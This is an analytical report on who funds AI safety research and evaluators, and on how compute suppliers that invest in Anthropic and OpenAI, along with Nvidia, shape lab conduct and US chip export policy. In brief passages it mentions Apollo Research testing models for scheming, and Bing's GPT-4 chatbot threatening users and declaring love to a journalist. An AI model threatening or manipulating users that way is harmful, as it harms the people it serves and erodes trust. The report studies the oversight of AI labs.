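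Outside researchers also need models to study and machines to run them on. Labs give out credits for their paid services, usually in small amounts. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for instance, has offered up to $1,000 in credits per project, which is enough to query a model many times but not to train one.

Larger gifts go through governments. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million and can add computing resources. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million in February 2026 and said that it would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Microsoft and Anthropic also back the project, as does Amazon Web Services, which offered cloud credits when it began. The labs' joint AI Safety Fund, set up in 2023 through their industry body,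 the Frontier Model Forum, started with a little over $10 million. It announced no new grants in the first ten months of 2026 and seems to be winding down.

Nvidia made the largest upstream gift. In October 2026, it committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, separately donate computing capacity to scientists and universities for science in general, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026).

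Nvidia's gift is worth $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's entire fund of about $34 million. Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion in the quarter to October, so at that rate it earns the gift's yearly value in less than an hour and a half. The gift probably costs Nvidia well under the stated value if that value is based on the price it charges customers.

By the same measure, the thirteen funders expect to give a total in 2026 equal to 2.4 percent of Nvidia's operating profit for one quarter, or a little over two days' worth. Nvidia could double the field's budget with little effect on its profits.

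But it is not clear that the field could spend the money well. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its grants, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has an interest in saying so when it is recruiting, but its actions are consistent with the claim. It has raised its grantees' budgets for salaries and compute, cut the number of people who must approve a grant, and started paying founders to create new organisations. It is also trying to build up the field before new donors arrive, because organisations need time to hire and more money later cannot make up for lost years.

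### Who pays the evaluators

Independent evaluators test the labs' models and publish what they find, but an evaluator paid by a lab has a reason to please it. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, including a large 2024 grant through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. It does accept free model access and computing credits from labs. It could hardly do its work without them, because evaluators can't buy unreleased models. This gives the labs nonfinancial leverage over METR, since a lab that dislikes a report can be slower to share its next model.

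Apollo Research, a London group known for testing whether models scheme, started on grants from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, and others. The foundation of the German technology investor Jan Beckers has also supported it. Apollo has been more willing than METR to take commercial contracts alongside its grants. This reduces its dependence on a few donors but makes it rely more on customers it may have to criticise.

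OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch said it should have been more open. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but the lack of disclosure gave outsiders less reason to trust the score.

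Having several funders makes a research group more secure. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five main supporters for FAR.AI in 2025, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the labs' own AI Safety Fund, so FAR.AI could probably survive the loss of the smaller ones. Redwood depends much more on Coefficient.

### Funders who own part of what they fund scrutiny of

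Critics of this arrangement worry that a funder with shares in a lab will avoid paying for work that might hurt the lab. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic was worth about $500 million in November 2025, and Anthropic's value has since risen several times over. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

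Tuna told Forbes India that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They no longer stand to gain personally from the stake, but a higher share price would still give the nonprofit more money for causes they care about.

Coefficient's newer rule goes further. Since October 2026 it has by default given its equity in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, whose *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) confirms the arrangement. The foundation buys mosquito nets and has no say in AI policy, so Coefficient's grantmakers gain nothing for their own programmes when an AI company does well. The rule does not cover Moskovitz's own fortune, which came from Facebook, whose parent, Meta, runs a frontier lab.

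Berger replied to Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The work it has funded is probably a better defence. Redwood investigated OpenAI, and Epoch's data is as useful to the labs' critics as to the labs. A grant for work that could seriously damage Anthropic would be a tougher test of its independence, but outsiders cannot see which proposals a funder turned down.

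When funding is concentrated, a large donor has influence even without owning shares. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. Other applicants will have noticed, whether or not the decision was justified.

A second worry is that the budget could shrink if AI companies lose value. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how exposed the field would be if the labs lost about 80 percent of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of a 10 percent chance of such a fall, but would have guessed higher. Chen,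 who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so the older fortunes might fall along with the new ones.

The $144 billion that Anthropic and its employees have set aside would be worth about $29 billion if Anthropic's shares fell to a fifth of their November price. Another of Chen's commenters thought this might not matter much, since safety money is less useful if AI has stalled. That holds if the shares fall because the technology disappoints. If they fall because of a price war among labs, the models will be just as capable and there will be less money to test them. If an accident caused the fall, outside investigators would lose their funding just when governments most needed them.

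## What suppliers that are also investors can demand of labs

A frontier lab that loses a compute supplier has fewer alternatives than a research group that loses a donor, and several of the lab's suppliers also own part of it. Amazon sells compute to Anthropic, owns shares in it, resells its Claude models and builds competing models. Google does the same, and Microsoft has all four roles with OpenAI.

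Each role gives the supplier a different kind of leverage over the lab. As a seller, Amazon decides how many machines Anthropic gets and when. As an investor, it can withhold further funding. As a reseller, it bills customers who buy Claude through their Amazon accounts. *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Reuters, 2026) reports that cloud partners were collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025. As a competitor, Amazon can use what it learns in the other roles. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

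Reselling also seems to have become more expensive for Anthropic. Reuters put the clouds' fee at about 16 cents per dollar of resold sales in 2025. In the first half of 2026, resold sales came to about $7.8 billion, and fees to channel partners, which include the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the clouds received the whole increase, their fee reached about 35 cents per dollar.

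### The deals

Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's public filing, as Alba and colleagues report it. The AMD figures come from an earlier draft, which Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) describes. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports Microsoft's investment and its original $30 billion contract.

| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to buy | What the supplier has invested, lent or promised |
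|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | About $18 billion since 2023, up to $15 billion more |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, through 2033 | About $23 billion, up to $20 billion more |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, up from $30 billion in November 2025 | Up to $5 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Nothing reported |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Up to $42 billion of loans |
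| AMD | More than $20 billion of chips and servers | Up to $5 billion |
| Nvidia | No direct contract on this scale | Up to $10 billion in November 2025, $10 billion at the listing |

Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft the agreed amounts whether or not it uses their machines. It has agreed to spend about three dollars with Amazon and Google for every dollar they have invested or promised to invest.

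The promised money comes with conditions. Amazon will release its remaining $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit. Google's next $20 billion depends on performance targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from contracts attached to the filing, that these targets concern revenue, though the companies redacted the numbers. Anthropic never receives Broadcom's loans as cash and can use them only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment. The lab therefore gets more money by selling more and installing more machines, and none of the reported conditions concerns safety.

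OpenAI's contracts are private, so their terms come from company announcements and press reports:

| Supplier | What OpenAI agreed to buy | What the supplier has invested or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services, October 2025 | About $13 billion since 2019, for a stake of about 27% in October 2025 |
| Nvidia | Use of 5 gigawatts of its systems, February 2026 | $30 billion |
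| Amazon | $38 billion, November 2025; $100 billion more, February 2026 | $15 billion, up to $35 billion more on conditions |
| Oracle | About $300 billion over five years, from 2027 | No stake in OpenAI reported |

Nvidia had planned to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed its chips, but settled for a smaller purchase of shares. Press reports said Amazon would invest its remaining $35 billion if OpenAI went public or achieved AGI.

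Microsoft's terms with OpenAI have loosened. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, and until October 2025 it had the first right to supply any new capacity. In spring 2026 its licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, stopped being exclusive, and Amazon began selling OpenAI's models too. In return, Microsoft now keeps all the revenue from OpenAI models on its cloud instead of passing on 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*.

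### A dollar's round trip

Suppose Dunlin's cloud provider buys $1 of new Dunlin shares, and Dunlin spends the dollar on the provider's compute, which costs 60 cents to supply. This is what happens to the provider:

| Step | Cash | Operating profit | Dunlin shares held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider buys the shares | −$1.00 | 0 | +$1.00 |
| Dunlin pays for compute | +$1.00 | +$1.00 | 0 |
| Provider supplies the compute | −$0.60 | −$0.60 | 0 |
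| Total | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | +$1.00 |

The provider reports 40 cents of operating profit although no outside customer has paid anyone. In effect, it has swapped computing that cost it 60 cents for shares that it values at a dollar. If the shares become worthless, it will record the $1 loss below the operating line, so the earlier operating profit will stand. If they double in value, it will record a $1 gain without selling anything.

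A chipmaker that invests a dollar in a lab gets less of it back. If the lab's cloud provider spends 40 cents of that dollar on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would earn about 27 cents of operating profit at its 67 percent margin.

Suppliers' accounts already show large gains and losses on their stakes in labs. Amazon's net profit of $21.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. Microsoft records a share of OpenAI's losses, which reduced its net profit by $3.1 billion in the same quarter. Both amounts are recorded outside operating profit, so cloud margins reflect sales to the lab but not gains or losses on the stake.

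The suppliers' own investments probably account for less of their reported revenue from Anthropic than the size of the deals suggests. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. Its compute has cost about $26 billion since the start of 2025, so customers paid for most of it. OpenAI's revenue covered less than 40 percent of its costs in 2025, so investors must have paid for much of its compute. But most of that year's new money came from SoftBank and others, so Microsoft was mainly being paid with other investors' money.

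Suppliers have long financed their customers. In the late 1990s Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent billions to the companies that bought its products, and many could not repay after the market collapsed. When a supplier finances an AI lab, the arrangement amounts to ordinary credit if the lab finds enough paying customers, but otherwise the supplier's past profits will turn out to have been overstated. Some of suppliers' profits from AI are therefore provisional, and the large commitments for later years could increase that share.

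### Influence without votes

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither can vote these shares. Amazon has no board seat and no right to send an observer, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that court documents showed the same for Google. Amazon's contract also caps its stake at 12 percent, and Amazon chose not to waive this limit, so the cap must count shares differently from the 14.7 percent figure. If either company sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting shares, according to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus.

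Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. The authority found this influence even though Microsoft had no directors on OpenAI's board, so a supplier's lack of board votes is weak evidence that it has no influence.

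The best inside account of the rights suppliers hold instead of votes is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. It draws on documents the staff obtained about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that, to varying degrees, the cloud companies had rights to be consulted, to exercise some control, to receive a share of revenue and to demand exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The cloud companies also received sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. The staff worried that such terms would make it harder for labs to change suppliers and for other developers to obtain compute and engineers. The report is about competition, and the deals have since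 grown and changed, so it is a better guide to the kinds of rights a supplier can obtain than to the contracts of 2026.

### What those rights could do for safety, or against it

The same right can serve either purpose:

| What the supplier controls | A use that would make AI safer | A use that would make it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Require safety tests before a large training run | Require the lab to drop a restriction on its customers |
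| Capacity | Withhold machines until the lab has contained a misbehaving model | Favour whichever lab releases models fastest |
| Exclusivity | Leave a reckless lab with no other supplier | Leave a careful lab short of machines for research |
| Technical information | Notice a dangerous training run | Release the lab's model without its safeguards |
| Further investment | Pay after an outside safety audit | Pay after a revenue target |

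Contracts limit suppliers' power to cut off capacity, some more than others. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel their leases unless the other defaults, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. By contrast, Cape Fear Advisors reads SpaceX's prospectus as letting either side cancel its deal with Anthropic, and CNA gives a notice period of 90 days. Those terms date from a smaller version of the deal. If they still apply, SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, could end the supply in three months. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines are ready, nearly as much as its average monthly spending on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

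A supplier could also punish Anthropic without ending a contract. Anthropic warns investors that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers. They could reprice its short-term contracts soonest.

An investor's technical access to a lab's model has already caused trouble. Microsoft's licence let it build OpenAI's GPT-4 into Bing search in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released the model. The chatbot soon threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against integrating the model too quickly, but Microsoft already had the model and could act on its own judgement.

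### Has a supplier ever asked for safety?

The closest recorded example of a safety check shared by a lab and a supplier that invested in it is the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft staff that reviewed risky releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the panel's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

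When Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new terms in October 2025, they said that Microsoft's licence would also cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". They did not say what the guardrails were or who would decide whether they were adequate. The phrase could mean protections that OpenAI puts on Microsoft's use of the models, which would make it a condition on the supplier rather than the lab.

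Elon Musk came closer to setting a condition for compute. When SpaceX announced its first deal with Anthropic in May 2026, he wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take the machines back if the lab's AI acted to harm humanity. He did not say what would count as harm. If SpaceX could cancel for any reason, it could take the machines back in that case without a harm condition, and it could also do so to train its own models.

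The clash with the Pentagon in early 2026 over Anthropic's rules for military use gave its suppliers a stake in a safety decision. Reuters reported in March that Dario Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that some investors were pushing to calm it down. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic's legal challenge to the Pentagon. Jassy may have asked Amodei to compromise or only asked for information, and Anthropic did not drop its rules. But a supplier with government contracts has a clear reason to want a lab to settle.

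No supplier is publicly known to have made compute or money conditional on a specific safety measure at a frontier lab. Companies have blacked out large parts of their contracts, so such a clause could exist. That seems unlikely, because a cloud company that had insisted on safety tests would probably advertise it, and the lab would have little reason to object.

Competition makes it awkward for suppliers to enforce safety demands. If Google ordered Anthropic to delay a dangerous model by six months, the delay would protect the public but also shield Gemini from competing with that model. Anthropic, its other investors and competition authorities would all suspect Google of trying to help Gemini. A requirement to publish the results of an outside test would raise less suspicion because it would not delay the model.

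As an owner, Amazon has the opposite incentive. At the price of 23 November, its non-voting shares in Anthropic were worth about $165 billion, while its cloud contract averages $11 billion of sales a year. An accident that cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth would cost Amazon about $17 billion on paper, more than a year of those sales. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to want Anthropic to avoid accidents, and an equally strong reason to oppose any long delay that would lower the share price. It gains nothing from avoiding harms that don't affect the share price.

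### What the labs can threaten in return

A supplier that mistreats a lab can lose a customer it has built facilities for. Amazon's Rainier data-centre campus exists to train and run Anthropic's models. Anthropic also gives Amazon's own chips a credible user, which Amazon needs to win customers from Nvidia. In Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment*, an Amazon manager recalls lending Anthropic an early chip for a weekend, when one of the lab's employees found a flaw in the software that prepares programs to run on it. Two people familiar with the matter told Semafor that Anthropic's agreement to use the chips was separate from Amazon's investment, which would mean that Amazon was not simply buying a customer.

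In October 2025, OpenAI got its supplier AMD to grant it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI can buy them in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. Suppliers like AMD, which have one dominant competitor, will pay a lot to win a famous customer.

The suppliers' own investors are also watching the labs. According to a report relayed by The Decoder, one Anthropic deal made up more than 40 percent of Google's contracted future cloud revenue in spring 2026. Oracle's share price fell 45 percent in the months after it announced its OpenAI contract, partly because Oracle was borrowing heavily to build data centres. A lab that could not pay would hurt Oracle far more than Google, which has search advertising to fall back on.

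Labs are vulnerable to suppliers' demands because they cannot easily leave. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single supplier can stop all its work, but it tells investors that moving work between providers would be "costly, time-consuming". A supplier could quickly find other tenants for its machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent this year. It also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably under half. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative because it is unclear exactly how many of the chips sold were running and how Google and Meta divide theirs.

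The two labs together account for about half of the roughly $2 trillion of revenue that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have under contract, much more than their share of machines worldwide. One measure counts machines and the other counts dollars owed to four companies, but the comparison suggests how much leverage suppliers and labs have over each other. A supplier could replace either lab as a tenant today, but it would struggle much more to replace the contracts that justify the data centres it is still building.

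Epoch AI illustrates how the balance could shift toward the labs. If the two labs start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 40 percent of it after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Once they have 40 percent, a supplier that withheld machines from a lab over a safety failure would have few other customers large enough to take them.

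## How chipmakers and cloud providers influence compute policy

The fifth premise is that profit gives upstream firms leverage over compute policy. These firms may make few safety demands of labs, but they often press governments for what they want. The US government has made several large decisions about chips since January 2025, so it is possible to compare what each company wanted with what it got.

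Nvidia, the main example, could get its way in Washington for three reasons. It can pay for lobbyists. It controls a scarce product, so officials who want data centres have to deal with it. And so many people's savings depend on its share price that a president might protect it even if nobody asked. Of these, only the lobbying money comes directly from profit. Nvidia's control of a scarce product doesn't depend on profit, and its share price depends mostly on the profits investors expect in the future.

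### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Everyone else, including Singapore and Malaysia, faced limits stated in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. A big American cloud company could get blanket permission to build abroad if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country facing limits.

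Nvidia, which sells to almost everyone, called the rule misguided, and Oracle also attacked it. Microsoft asked the new administration to keep the security requirements and drop the quantity limits, which would have constrained its own data centres. Anthropic wanted a stricter rule. OpenAI wanted to keep the three country groups but move more countries into the top one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

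Nvidia got what it wanted, but this is weak evidence of its power. Other companies and several foreign governments had also complained, and President Trump was about to announce chip deals in the Gulf that the rule would have complicated. Nvidia had also failed to prevent the rule. It spent only $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, while officials were writing the rule, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

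### Selling chips to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, making it just weak enough to satisfy earlier US limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted it anyway, without giving Nvidia time to sell its inventory or fill its orders. The company wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold chips, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). That same week, NPR had reported that the administration was shelving the restriction after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Trump's Florida club. If the dinner influenced the policy, the effect lasted only a few days.

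The administration reversed itself in July, after Huang met the president. In August the White House announced that Nvidia would get its licences and give the government 15 percent of its H20 sales in China, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. Huang's access probably helped, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also tied the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese magnets, which American factories needed.

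In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, this time in exchange for a 25 percent share of the sales. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by total processing performance (TPP), though The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* puts its performance at about double the H20's. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) credits the decision to months of lobbying by Huang. The decision also came soon after a trade truce with Beijing.

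Nvidia argues that sales to China keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei, its main Chinese rival, of customers. Opponents reply that Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else, and that China's armed forces could use it too. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia had promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic two months earlier, so a supplier's investment doesn't always stop a lab from criticizing its sales. Amodei's position also suits Anthropic commercially, because Chinese labs compete with it.

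The H200 decision has earned Nvidia very little. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped. Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases, and in 2025 it reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy a different Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

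### Amazon and Microsoft against Nvidia

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia said its sales abroad took nothing from American buyers and, with White House support, lobbied hard against the measure. Negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

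In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had publicly supported the bill and that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. The evidence for Amazon's position is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. Both companies had a commercial motive, since they were short of chips and the bill would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. Anthropic also supported the bill.

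On this bill, Nvidia's largest customers wanted Congress to restrict its sales, which contradicts the premise that upstream firms share one interest. They disagreed because chips were scarce. When Nvidia can't make enough chips, it can charge high prices, but every buyer also has a reason to ask the government for priority, and this gives Nvidia powerful opponents.

The side with the larger lobbying budget lost. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million on federal lobbying in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. That comes to at least $8 million for 2025, compared with about $6 million for Nvidia, according to Infobae. These totals cover all of each company's lobbying, and Microsoft may have spent little of it on this bill. Still, the White House's support seems to have mattered more than money.

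### Megaspeed and the return of Jensen Huang

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, grew out of a Chinese gaming and cloud firm and committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, a New York Times investigation first set out the allegation that Megaspeed was supplying Chinese companies with restricted chips or access to them, as Shilov summarises in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The Justice Department says it is conducting a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

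On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials regarded Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, as a Chinese intelligence asset, and that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang (no relation). China denies the allegation. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November, after a report of another affair with an Nvidia executive.

What Nvidia knew about its customer Megaspeed matters more for chip policy than the affair. In June 2025, Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Five months later, while Nvidia was fighting the GAIN AI Act, Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found no diversion of its chips to China. He told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's investigations at the time had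 not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

When Congress and the administration were weighing chip sales to China, the company that profited from those sales was also the best-informed witness. The Times reported that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the sequence alone doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the case.

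Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, though its business was doing well. On 17 November its board said it did not intend to bring him back. The next day, under an interim chief executive, the company reported record sales and raised its growth forecast for the following year from 70 to 75 percent, according to WAM's *Nvidia posts quarterly revenue of $115 billion, beating expectations* (2026). The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

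Trump's stated reason was that Huang's leadership was necessary for both Nvidia and the American economy to prosper, according to KIOS's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026). Nvidia's shares rose 33 percent on the news of his return. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* (2026), Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said Huang was "too big to be fired", but that it would be impossible to know how far the administration or the shareholders had driven the decision.

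Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Huang told senators that the president had called to ask about his family and that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return.

Nvidia's economic weight seems to have helped it get its chief executive back, but it did not get easier rules. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, so American firms need a licence to supply them. A week earlier, the department had restricted Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, cited the reinstatement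 as a reason for Congress to act on chip exports.

### Location checks and the defence bill

By early December 2026, three chip measures had got past the last committee chair who could keep them out of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill was not yet law, and the White House could still press for changes.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location. Either tracking was less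 difficult than the industry group had claimed, or Nvidia solved the problem very quickly under pressure from senators.

Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a draft with a permanent ban. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, and Trump already opposes selling them to China, so the ban would mostly make it harder for him or a later president to change course. Trump's refusal to allow Blackwell sales also shows a limit to what Huang's access has achieved.

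The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that the Dutch company ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to Chinese chip factories. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it has far more at stake there than Nvidia, which would, if anything, benefit from weaker Chinese chip factories. Lawmakers softened one provision so that the toolmakers would need permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them.

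Huang's troubles helped these bills, but the bills began earlier. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act in January. Members of both parties also attacked Nvidia in the hearings. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang he didn't care how rich or indispensable people thought Huang was (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). After closed hearings, Brian Mast, another Republican committee chair, said Nvidia probably had the export controls of a video game chipmaker (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*).

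Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, put the party at about 255 House seats and at least 54 Senate seats the morning after the election, and by December the count was at least 259 and 56. Democratic leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's export decisions, and House Democrats are already examining whether Nvidia shares associated with Lutnick's family influenced him. Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists. But Democrats will find it easier to question Nvidia than to legislate against it, because 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto bills.

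The table sets out what the companies wanted from each decision:

| Decision | Nvidia | Cloud companies | Labs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Against | Oracle against; Microsoft for looser limits | Anthropic for; OpenAI for a looser version | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Against | No clear position | Anthropic for | Imposed, then eased for a share of sales |
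| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Against | Microsoft for; Amazon reportedly for | Anthropic for | Left out of the defence bill |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | For | No clear position | Anthropic against | Allowed for a share of sales |
| Chip Security Act, 2026 | Doubted that tracking would work | No clear position | No clear position | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |

Nvidia got the chip policy it wanted whenever the White House agreed with it. When the White House disagreed in April 2025, Nvidia lost $4.5 billion, even though it was already one of the most profitable companies in the world. The president's support is therefore a better predictor of chip policy than Nvidia's profits. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, clearly had some influence over that support, but so did the trade talks with China and the prospect of the government receiving a share of the sales.

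### What the companies spend on lobbying

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae takes the amounts from the companies' filings:

| Company | Lobbying, July to September 2026 ($ million) | Revenue, same quarter ($ billion) | Lobbying per $100,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.15 | 115.8 (to 25 October) | $1.86 |
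| Anthropic | 2.11 | 16.96 | $12.44 |
| OpenAI | 1.53 | not published | not known |

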